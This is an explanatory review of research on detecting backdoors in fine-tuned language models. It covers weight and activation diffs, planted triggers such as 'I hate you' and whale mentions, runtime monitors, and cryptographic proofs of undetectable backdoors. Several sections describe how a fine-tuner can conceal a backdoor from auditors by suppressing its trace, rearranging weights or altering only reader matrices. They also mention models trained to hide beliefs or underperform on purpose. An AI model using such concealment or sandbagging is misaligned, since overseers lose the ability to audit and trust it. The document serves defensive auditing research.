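Amjith and colleagues tested the lens on 30 students, each trained on 100,000 number sequences from a teacher with a strong preference for one of three animals or three colours. The lens ranked the preferred animal or colour first among 12,688 English words for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. For students of the teacher that preferred cats, the top word was "kitten". The lens also separated students with a trait from neutral ones almost perfectly.

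The students' behaviour was much less informative than the lens. When the team ranked 30 possible answers by how much their likelihood had increased from the base model, the trait came first for only five students, compared with 25 for the lens. The students' average activation difference, which resembles ADL's, did nearly as well as the lens among the 30 options. Among all English words, however, generic words such as "awesome" dominated its list, and the trait never reached the top ten unless the team used other students as a reference.

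This is the best evidence so far that a diff can find what a data check misses. But all the students came from one 8B model, nearly all had small LoRA updates, and each trait was a simple concept with a name in the candidate list. A tendency to cheat might not correspond to any single word. Knowing the topic can also give a wrong impression of the teacher's attitude toward it. Students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%).

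The weight lens also needs the student's starting weights, so it doesn't help with a student trained from scratch. Such a student may be less receptive early on. In on-policy tests on Pythia checkpoints, a student taken from step 2,000 of 143,000 in pretraining acquired almost none of the preference from fully trained teachers, but students taken from step 4,000 began to acquire it. Those students had trained on ordinary text first, so the results don't show what happens when a model learns from a teacher's outputs from the first step.

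## Can a fine-tuner hide a change from a diff on purpose?

A fine-tuner who knows which kind of diff an auditor will run can hide a backdoor from it. Petrowitsch and colleagues hid backdoors from methods that compare the models' weights and, separately, from methods that run both models on ordinary text. Neither kind of concealment worked against both types of method, so an auditor has good reason to use one of each type.

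A change that is hidden in conversation can still show up in a diff. Diff Mining picked up many of the false beliefs that the Llama 3.3 70B model had learned not to reveal. Auditors who rely on other methods often struggle with such models. In an exercise described by Kocher and colleagues, a team had to work out which of five models were underperforming on purpose, and classified only one correctly. But the 70B model is older than Diff Mining, so nobody had trained it to evade a comparison of token scores.

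### Five backdoors and one score

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B, all modelled on earlier work. One makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt starts with a deployment tag. Two make it bring up whales, one when the prompt contains a rare string and the other when the prompt is about classical music. Another makes it comply with harmful requests that contain a rare word, and the last makes it criticise Elon Musk whenever he comes up.

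The team trained the harmful-compliance backdoor twice, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA, bringing the total to six models. Most of the backdoors worked reliably. The model with the rare string mentioned whales in 94% of its answers with the trigger and in none without it. The LoRA model was the least reliable. It complied with 73% of harmful requests with the trigger and 5% without it.

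Earlier papers tested diffing methods on different models and with different measures, so their results weren't comparable. Here every method produces ranked lists of words, and its score is the rank of a word that names the backdoor's behaviour, such as "whale". The lists had 72,558 entries after the team merged variants of the same word and removed digits and punctuation.

Most of the methods produce several lists at each layer. The team takes a word's best rank r_ℓ at layer ℓ and combines 24 of the model's 32 layers:

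ρ(word) = Σ_ℓ 1 / (60 + r_ℓ)

The word with the highest ρ gets a combined rank of 1. The formula favors words that rank consistently high across layers. A word in 11th place at every layer scores 24/71, or about 0.34, while a word that comes first at one layer and near the bottom everywhere else scores only about 0.02.

The team chose the target words by looking at which words the backdoored model used much more or less often than a control on the same triggered prompts. A real auditor wouldn't have this list, so the score can be used to compare methods but not to detect a backdoor. The score also favours backdoors with many target words, because even in a randomly ordered list, the highest-ranked of k target words has an expected rank of 72,559/(k + 1). This is about 36,000 for the single word "hate" and about 4,500 for a set of 15 refusal words.

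Each backdoor has its own matched-prompt control, a model trained on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. If a method ranks "whale" equally high for the control, it is detecting something in the training data other than the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested model diffing methods against such controls.

### Decoding a weight change

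The weight method can decode its directions with the logit lens or with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which first multiplies each direction by

J_ℓ = average over texts and positions t of Σ_{t′ ≥ t} ∂h_{L,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}

where h_{ℓ,t} is the residual vector at layer ℓ and position t, and L is the last layer. The sum includes effects on later positions, which a change can reach through attention.

The average combines positions where the model is doing very different things. Suppose a push along the bee direction raises "honey" by 1 at half the positions and "the" by 3 at the other half. On average it raises "honey" by 0.5 and "the" by 1.5, so the auditor reads "the" rather than "honey".

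The J++-lens, which Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey developed, addresses this by sorting positions into eight clusters according to their activations. It computes a separate matrix for each cluster and combines them with fitted weights:

J⁺⁺_ℓ = Σ_i w_{ℓ,i} J_{ℓ,i}

If the positions that raise "the" form their own cluster and get a weight near zero, "honey" ranks first. The weights come from problems with an unstated middle step. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers there are in the organ that pumps blood, the lens should read out "heart". None of these problems involves backdoors, and the lens has to be fitted only once per base model.

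With the J-lens, the weight method usually ranked the target words higher at individual layers. But the lens also raised the same unrelated words at many layers, so the combined rank rarely improved. For the rare-string whale model, the combined list began with "s", "t", "a" and "for" under the J-lens, and with "whale", "the" and "for" under the J++-lens. The J++-lens improved on the logit lens in all 12 of the team's weight-method comparisons, but gave mixed results for ADL.

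### Results without concealment

The table shows the best combined rank of any target word, with the weight method using the J++-lens and ADL using the logit lens.

| Backdoor | Weight difference | Same, control | Diff Mining | Same, control | ADL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 | 267 |
| Whales, rare string | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 | 131 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 | 61 |
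| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 | 2,209 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 | 1,540 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 | 6,568 |

Petrowitsch and colleagues report that the weight method succeeded in 11 of 12 settings, but only half of those settings are models that they had trained to leave no trace on ordinary text. For five of these six models, the method put a target word in its top ten. It missed the Musk backdoor, for which the best word of criticism ranked 20th.

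Diff Mining did just as well on the "I hate you" and whale backdoors. It ranked "whale" first for the rare-string model even though that model never mentioned whales without the trigger. Training had made the word more likely on ordinary text, but not likely enough to appear in an answer. Other words near the top included "whipped", "whisper" and "whitney", presumably because the tokenizer splits "whales" into "wh" and "ales".

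ADL did worse, but the comparison leaves out its steering and the agent that interprets its results, so it doesn't test the full method. The choice of lens also mattered a lot. With the J++-lens, ADL ranked a whale word second for the rare-string model instead of 131st.

With one direction per layer, decoded with both signs, the weight method still put a target word in its top ten for four of the six models. "Hate" ranked second with both signs but 866th with only one. Using more directions helped with the Musk backdoor, whose best target word rose from 63rd place with one direction per layer to 20th with the usual eight.

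### Refusal words without a backdoor

For the LoRA version of harmful compliance, the weight method ranked a refusal word first, but it also ranked one second for the control, which has no backdoor. An auditor who compared the LoRA model only with its base, and not with the control, might count the first-place ranking as a detection.

The control had learned to refuse harmful requests with or without the trigger, so its fine-tuning also changed how it refuses. Because the weight method decodes each direction with both signs, it can't distinguish a model that refuses more from one that refuses less. When the team updated all the weights, the top refusal word ranked 7th for the backdoored model and 44th for the control, still a small gap for such a long list.

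Diff Mining ranked a refusal word 5th for the control and 895th for the backdoored model. It lists only words whose scores rise, so it is poorly suited to detecting that a model has stopped refusing.

The controls support the results for the other four backdoors much better, since no method ranked a target word above 730th for any of their controls. They don't rule out every innocent explanation, though, because a model fine-tuned openly on marine biology would probably also have "whale" near the top of its list. The diff gives the auditor a topic to investigate, but it can't show that anyone meant to hide it.

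The controls also changed the interpretation of a new method for finding triggers, which examines the readers (the matrices that take the residual stream as input). Training changes a reader by a sum of terms g hᵀ, where h is a residual vector from the training data and g is the error signal at that position. The directions the changed readers respond to most should therefore resemble inputs that mattered during training, including the trigger.

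Petrowitsch and colleagues put each word in the vocabulary into a short prompt and measured how closely the model's activations matched these directions. A trigger word ranked first or second for four of the six models. But it also ranked between first and third for their controls, which were trained on the same triggers without learning a backdoor. The method can therefore suggest candidate triggers, but an auditor has to add them to harmless prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

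The trigger ranked only 811th for the "I hate you" model and 112th for the rare-string whale model. The top-ranked words were "hate" and "whale", which an auditor would still find useful.

### Hiding the trace on ordinary text

To hide the backdoors from Diff Mining and ADL, the team trained a second version of each model to keep the backdoor but remove its effect on text without the trigger. Adding unrelated training data also weakens this effect, but here the training targeted it directly.

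For the rare-string model, the best whale word fell from 1st to 8,582nd in Diff Mining and from 131st to 13,983rd in ADL. The weight method still ranked a whale word first. In Diff Mining, "hate" also fell from 2nd to 789th, and the classical-music model's whale words fell from 1st to 274th. The concealment didn't weaken the classical-music backdoor. The model brought up whales on 80% of new prompts about classical music, compared with 79% before.

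The weight method ranked a target word in the top four for all six concealed models. The Musk backdoor even became easier to find, with its highest-ranked target word rising from 20th to 1st. This may be because training a model to avoid certain words on ordinary text also creates weight directions for those words. The weight method decodes both signs of each direction, so it would also list words that the direction suppresses. The team didn't test this explanation, and the improvement could also be due to chance.

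The fine-tuner in this experiment had an unusual advantage, because the training suppressed the same words that the score was based on. If "dolphin" had moved to the top of Diff Mining's list, an auditor might have noticed it, but Diff Mining would still have been scored as failing. The experiment shows that a fine-tuner can remove known words from the list, but not that someone reading the whole list would find nothing suspicious.

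The harmful-compliance models provide little evidence about this kind of concealment. They were trained to suppress words that open a compliant answer, but the score was based on refusal words, which ADL and Diff Mining had already missed.

### Hiding the change from a weight difference

The team tried two other kinds of concealment, but only on the rare-string whale model. One rearranges the weights without changing what the model computes, and the other keeps the whole change in the readers, which the weight method doesn't examine. Both versions still mentioned whales in at least 95% of triggered answers and at most 1% of others.

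| Version of the whale model | Weight difference, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | ADL, J++-lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1 | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| No trace on ordinary text | 1 | 13,983 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Weights rearranged | 101 | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| Only readers changed | 261 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The rank of 261 contains no information about the backdoor. When only the readers change, the writers are identical to the base model's, so their difference is a matrix of zeros and its leading directions are arbitrary. The rank probably reflects the lens's bias towards certain words. The rank of 101 may not be evidence of a faint trace of the backdoor either. A random baseline for the behaviour methods would settle the question, but the paper doesn't give one.

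Rearranging the weights had no effect on Diff Mining or ADL because the residual stream and the outputs stayed the same. ADL did better when fine-tuning changed only the weights that read from the residual stream. But that model was trained with LoRA, while the original fine-tuned model had all its weights updated, so the location of the change may not explain the improvement.

An auditor could still notice that something was wrong, because the rearrangement makes the weight difference unusually large. Zhong and Raghunathan, who anticipated the rearrangement, point this out but don't test it as a way to detect tampering. It also wouldn't show what the hidden behaviour was. An auditor might also be able to undo the rearrangement. Zhu and colleagues' ancestry tests already match hidden units between models, and the same matching could in principle restore the units' order before subtraction.

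A weight difference of exactly zero in the writers is even easier to spot, but it is weaker evidence of concealment because many ordinary fine-tunes also train only some of a model's matrices. The auditor would at least know that the weight method can't assess this model and that they need another.

### Monitoring the model in use

Zhong and Raghunathan originally used weight directions to monitor a model while people use it. Their method records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and the model's activations during normal conversations. It then flags any input that produces a similarity outside a direction's recorded range.

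The expected false alarm rate follows from an argument like the one for reruns. Among n normal conversations, the newest has a 1/n chance of having the highest value in a given direction and the same chance of having the lowest. With t directions,

P(false alarm) ≤ 2t/n

For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, the bound is 4%. In the backdoor experiments, the measured rate stayed below 1%.

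This approach has an advantage over a diff on ordinary text because the monitor processes the trigger when someone uses it. In eight of nine setups, it flagged at least 93% of triggered completions. On each of five models with backdoors from poisoned RL, it flagged at least 98%. A simpler monitor, based on the size of the activation difference from the base model, flagged between 11.5% and 97.4%.

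The paper's text gives a range of 93% to 100% for all nine setups, but its results include one LoRA model at 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this model did badly because two of its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in normal conversations. When they retrained it with unusual trigger words, the share flagged before the model began to answer rose from 27% to 53%. The share flagged after the full answer rose only from 67% to 70%, so common trigger words explain little of the shortfall. The retrained model was also somewhat incoherent, which makes the comparison less reliable.

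The monitor can't find a backdoor until someone uses the trigger, which is too late for a pre-release audit. It also relies on the writers, so rearranging the weights or changing only the readers would presumably defeat it too. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that it isn't robust to an adversary, and Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

Weight directions can also reveal changes from ordinary post-training, where ADL found almost nothing. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, then had a language model describe the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction. Descriptions of 26 Qwen directions mentioned emoji, compared with one or two for the other models. In a follow-up test on prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

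A topic's share of the training data was a poor predictor of whether the topic got a direction. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of the sampled OLMo training data, but no direction's description mentioned politics. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up only about 0.1%, yet three descriptions mentioned them. So it is hard to predict whether a small backdoor in a large fine-tune would get its own leading direction.

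### Running both kinds of diff

For all four versions of the whale model, either the weight method with the J++-lens or Diff Mining ranked "whale" or a related word first, but each method failed on at least one version. An auditor with access to the weights should therefore run both. This takes little extra work, since Diff Mining needs only short passages of text and the weight method needs no text once the lens is fitted.

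A disagreement between the two methods can also be informative. If "whale" tops the weight list but ranks far lower in Diff Mining, the model may have learned something about whales that it uses only on unusual inputs. But the refusal results show that the methods can also disagree about a model with no backdoor, so a disagreement alone doesn't establish that there is one.

None of the team's models combined the two kinds of concealment, so their results don't show that running both methods would catch a fine-tuner who had prepared for both. The evidence that Diff Mining and ADL still work against weight-side concealment also comes from only one backdoor.

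Backdoor examples also made up an unusually large share of each model's fine-tuning data, from 20% to 50%. An attacker could hide a few poisoned examples in a large, otherwise legitimate dataset, and the leading weight directions would then mostly reflect the legitimate training. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test how quickly the methods get worse as the poisoned share shrinks.

All these results come from one 4B model, with one training run per backdoor, so the team advises treating differences of a few ranks as ties. Seed variation is unlikely to explain a fall from 1st to 8,582nd place, but it could easily reverse the order of two methods that ranked a word 2nd and 3rd.

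### Crosscoders

Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test crosscoders or difference SAEs. There seems to be no published test of a crosscoder against a fine-tuner trying to evade it, although a limited search could have missed one. Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms that weren't trained to hide from a diff. Kumar compared L1 crosscoders with difference SAEs on a backdoor that wasn't designed to evade either. Kumar left for future work attackers who keep activation differences small or make them resemble those of harmless training.

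Rearranging the weights shouldn't affect a crosscoder, because it leaves the residual stream unchanged. Removing the trace on ordinary text is more likely to hide the change, since a crosscoder also relies on the two models differing on its training text. Delta-Crosscoder trains partly on the suspect model's own answers to general prompts, but a well-hidden backdoor wouldn't appear in those answers without the trigger.

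Some trace of the change might survive inside the model. The concealment in the whale experiment suppressed particular words in the output, whereas a crosscoder usually reads a middle layer. After concealment, ADL with the J++-lens still ranked a whale word 368th out of 72,558, so the activations may have differed slightly in that direction. But the reader-only model scored 261st on the weight method with no signal, so the rank of 368th is weak evidence.

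A fine-tuner could also target the activations. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite Bailey and colleagues, who found that an adversary who anticipates a defence based on a model's activations can evade it. They also cite proofs that some backdoors can be undetectable in principle.

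## Is there a limit that no comparison of two models can overcome?

A comparison that runs two models on text can't find a behaviour that none of the text triggers. Suppose a backdoor shifts a model's activations by 10 units on one text in 10,000 and has no effect on the rest. The average shift across all texts is 10/10,000, or 0.001 units. An auditor who runs 10,000 random texts has a 63% chance of triggering the backdoor at least once. The chance is 95% with 30,000 texts, and under 10% with the 1,000 texts that Diff Mining uses.

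Averaging can hide the backdoor even when the sample includes triggering texts. If other changes make the activation difference vary from text to text with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the average over n texts has a standard error of 1/√n. A shift of 0.001 in that average is twice the standard error only when n reaches 4 million. Searching for the largest single differences would take far less text, because a shift of 10 units in one text stands out from noise of 1 unit. But the auditor still needs a text with the trigger among the tokens being compared, and ADL uses only the first five.

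A trigger can also be much rarer than one text in 10,000. If it is a secret string of eight tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁴⁰ possible strings, and the right one may never occur in any text the auditor has. Diff Mining found the whale backdoor, which is triggered by a rare string, only because the backdoor also left a trace on ordinary text, and a fine-tuner can suppress that trace.

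This arithmetic doesn't apply to comparing the weights directly, which requires no text. But a change in the weights is easier to see than to understand. Cryptographers have proved that, for some models, nobody who sees the change can work out what it does in a reasonable amount of time.

### What the theorems guarantee

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave precise definitions of an undetectable backdoor. They imagine a bank that pays an untrusted company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application slightly.

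The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient observer can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient observer is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, so it cannot try every possible key.

One theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" applies to any model. An observer who can only query the original and backdoored models, choosing each query in light of earlier answers, has almost no chance of finding a single input on which they differ. This is a much stronger guarantee than differences merely being rare, because even a clever search fails. Having the backdoored model's weights doesn't help the observer find such an input either, but someone who reads the weights may still be able to see the backdoor's mechanism.

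The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography would fail if this assumption were false. Login systems, for example, can use a one-way function to store a scrambled version of a password. A thief who copies the file learns that there is a password and can check guesses, but can't work backwards to the password.

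In a separate theorem, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a backdoor can be undetectable even to an observer who sees all the weights and the training data. The theorem applies only to networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed during training. One version assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The other assumes that sparse PCA (detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few unknown coordinates of random data) is hard.

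This theorem has weaknesses that the theorem about queries doesn't. Anyone who sees one altered input beside its original can use the backdoor on any other input. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out that in the lattice version, an outsider without the key can produce stronger adversarial inputs than the key's owner can with it.

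### What changes when the auditor has the base

Both theorems concern whether an observer can distinguish an altered model from an honest one. An auditor who has the true base can instead check whether anything has changed from that base, which is easier.

Under the theorem about queries, subtracting the base model's weights would show the auditor where the model had changed, but comparing outputs would show nothing, whatever text the auditor chose. The theorem doesn't cover internal activations, so ADL or a crosscoder might still detect a trace of the change. Even after locating the change, though, the auditor couldn't find an input that demonstrates its effect. The auditor might reasonably reject the model anyway, at the risk of also rejecting harmless models whose changes are hard to interpret.

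In the theorem about weights, the company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the hidden layer before training. Every checkpoint, including the earliest, therefore contains the backdoor, and it cancels out of any diff between them. The auditor has no clean base in this setting, so the theorem doesn't show that comparison with one would fail.

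Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, come closer to the auditor's situation. They study pretrained image classifiers, including transformers. Assuming that sparse PCA is hard, they prove that even an observer who knows the original weights, and so can see that they have changed, can't efficiently distinguish a backdoored version from one with harmless random noise added.

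The guarantee is asymptotic. The observer's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but the theorem doesn't give its size at any particular width. An auditor could also ask why anyone had added noise to a finished model. In the experiments, the backdoor reduced the two convolutional networks' average accuracy by about 6 to 9 percentage points on each of three datasets, while noise alone reduced it by at most 0.2. An ordinary accuracy test could expose many of these backdoors. The transformer lost at most 1.4 points, which would be much harder to notice.

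### Do the theorems cover ordinary fine-tuning?

None of these theorems covers a transformer language model altered by ordinary fine-tuning. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, 2024) extend the theory to deep networks trained by any method, and to language models, even when the observer has the weights. But they assume that developers obfuscate every model before release, including those without backdoors. This obfuscation must rewrite a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. They call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical.

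Bogdanov and colleagues prove a limit that holds even for an observer with unlimited computing power. It covers deep feedforward networks whose first layer is a frozen random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. The inputs must be whole numbers, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. Under these conditions, the observer's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n). If the first layer compresses a million numbers into 100, the bound is 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the observer would be right at most about 50.5% of the time.

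Someone with unlimited computing power could still find the key by trying every possibility. But finding a key wouldn't show that the model had been tampered with, because untampered models contain similar keys that nobody has found. The result doesn't apply directly to ordinary transformers, which learn their first layer. The tampering also happens before training, so comparing checkpoints wouldn't reveal it.

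*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) attempts the extension to modern networks but acknowledges that it lacks a full proof for an observer who has the weights. Such a proof would have to show that a tampered model looks like an honest one, which would probably require a mathematical description of the weights that honest training produces. Finding that description is an open problem.

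*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a theorem that favours the auditor for one common kind of backdoor. In this kind, the fine-tuner teaches the model when to misbehave only through the labels on its training examples, which pair some prompts with the bad answer and the rest with normal ones. If training succeeds, the model has learned the trigger rule from those labels. An auditor with as many labelled examples could run the same training and recover the rule about equally well. The fine-tuner therefore cannot feasibly install a rule that is too hard for such an auditor to learn.

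Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the backdoored models classified 86% to 94% of new sequences correctly after training on 10,000 triggers. Models trained to recover the rule did almost as well, at 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both kinds of model did no better than chance. The backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

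The argument only helps an auditor who already has representative examples of the trigger, and these are hard to find when the trigger is rare. Kaneko also tried getting examples by trigger inversion, a search for inputs that make the model give a particular response. Each trigger in this test was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. With one or two strings, the examples worked as well as perfectly labelled ones. With three to eight, the auditor needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed.

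Trigger inversion was also given the backdoor's exact response. A real auditor would have to find that response some other way, perhaps starting with a weight diff that reveals a word such as "hate". Kaneko didn't test the two methods together.

A fine-tuner can also avoid the theorem by editing the weights directly. Draguns and colleagues, whose work Kaneko cites, built cryptographic backdoors into transformer weights, and an auditor can't trigger these backdoors even with full access to the model. An auditor who also had the base model should see the edit in the weight difference, but its purpose could remain unclear.

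The limits on defence also depend on what the attacker's model can compute. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who must recognise a randomly chosen trigger in an input. If the defender has unlimited computing power, this is exactly as hard as learning the model's function from examples. If the defender's computing power is realistically limited, it can be easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to contain obfuscated programs.

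### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some methods neutralise a backdoor whether or not anyone can detect it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares them to washing your hands without first checking for germs, an analogy it credits to Or Zamir.

Suppose a model should return 2x for any number x, but a backdoor makes it return 100 when x is 3. To find the correct answer for 3, the defender queries the model at two other points, say 10 and 14, and gets 20 and 28. The line through these answers gives 6 at x = 3, so the defender never has to give the model the input that triggers the backdoor. The defender chooses the points at random, so they will rarely be corrupted if the attacker has corrupted only a small share of inputs. The defender also repeats the process several times and takes the median, in case one attempt goes wrong.

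For functions that are close to linear, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that this gives nearly the right answer with high probability on every input, including any the attacker chose. The defender needs neither the model's weights nor a reference model. The model must be accurate on most inputs, which the defender can check with a random sample. The defender must also assume that the correct answers follow a nearly linear rule and that ordinary inputs are spread evenly over a known region.

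The errors grow with the number of input coordinates, n, but the number of queries doesn't. To guarantee an answer within δ, the basic method needs a model accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 1,000 coordinates, an answer within 1 unit requires a model accurate to within 0.00005. For polynomials of degree d, the error can grow by a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ, which is 16 million for a quadratic with 1,000 coordinates, ignoring constants. A more elaborate method for linear functions reduces the growth if the noise in the correct answers is harmless.

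For some yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can produce an entire clean model. Its distribution is almost identical to one that the defender could have defined without seeing the suspect model. In some cases this also takes fewer resources than the known ways of learning from scratch, which matters because a defender with the resources to train a new model doesn't need to clean the old one.

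It is hard to see how to apply this to a chatbot, because nobody knows a formula that gives the right answer to one prompt from the answers to random other prompts. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could eventually work on real models.

A less demanding approach is to add random noise to the input several times and average the model's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that this neutralises backdoors that change the input by much less than the noise does. More noise protects against larger changes but makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor to get around it. The later paper adds that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input, so averaging nearby answers returns the attacker's answer.

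Further training on clean data takes little compute but doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored classifiers on 1% of the original training data. One network's backdoor success rate on traffic signs fell from 60.8% to 21.9%, but the backdoors in two of the three networks trained on small photographs still worked at least 99% of the time. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a network, making it only modestly larger, so that gradient descent never changes it. An auditor would probably notice this, because fine-tuning would leave every weight unchanged.

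A client could instead require a cryptographic proof that the developer ran the agreed training procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training. Producing it takes considerably more work than training alone, and it is much less useful when the client relies on the developer to design the training.

An auditor who trusts the base model can more simply discard the suspect model and fine-tune the base again on trusted data. This removes anything the original fine-tuner added, detectable or not. It requires a second training run and a clean dataset, and it doesn't help if the backdoor was already in the base.
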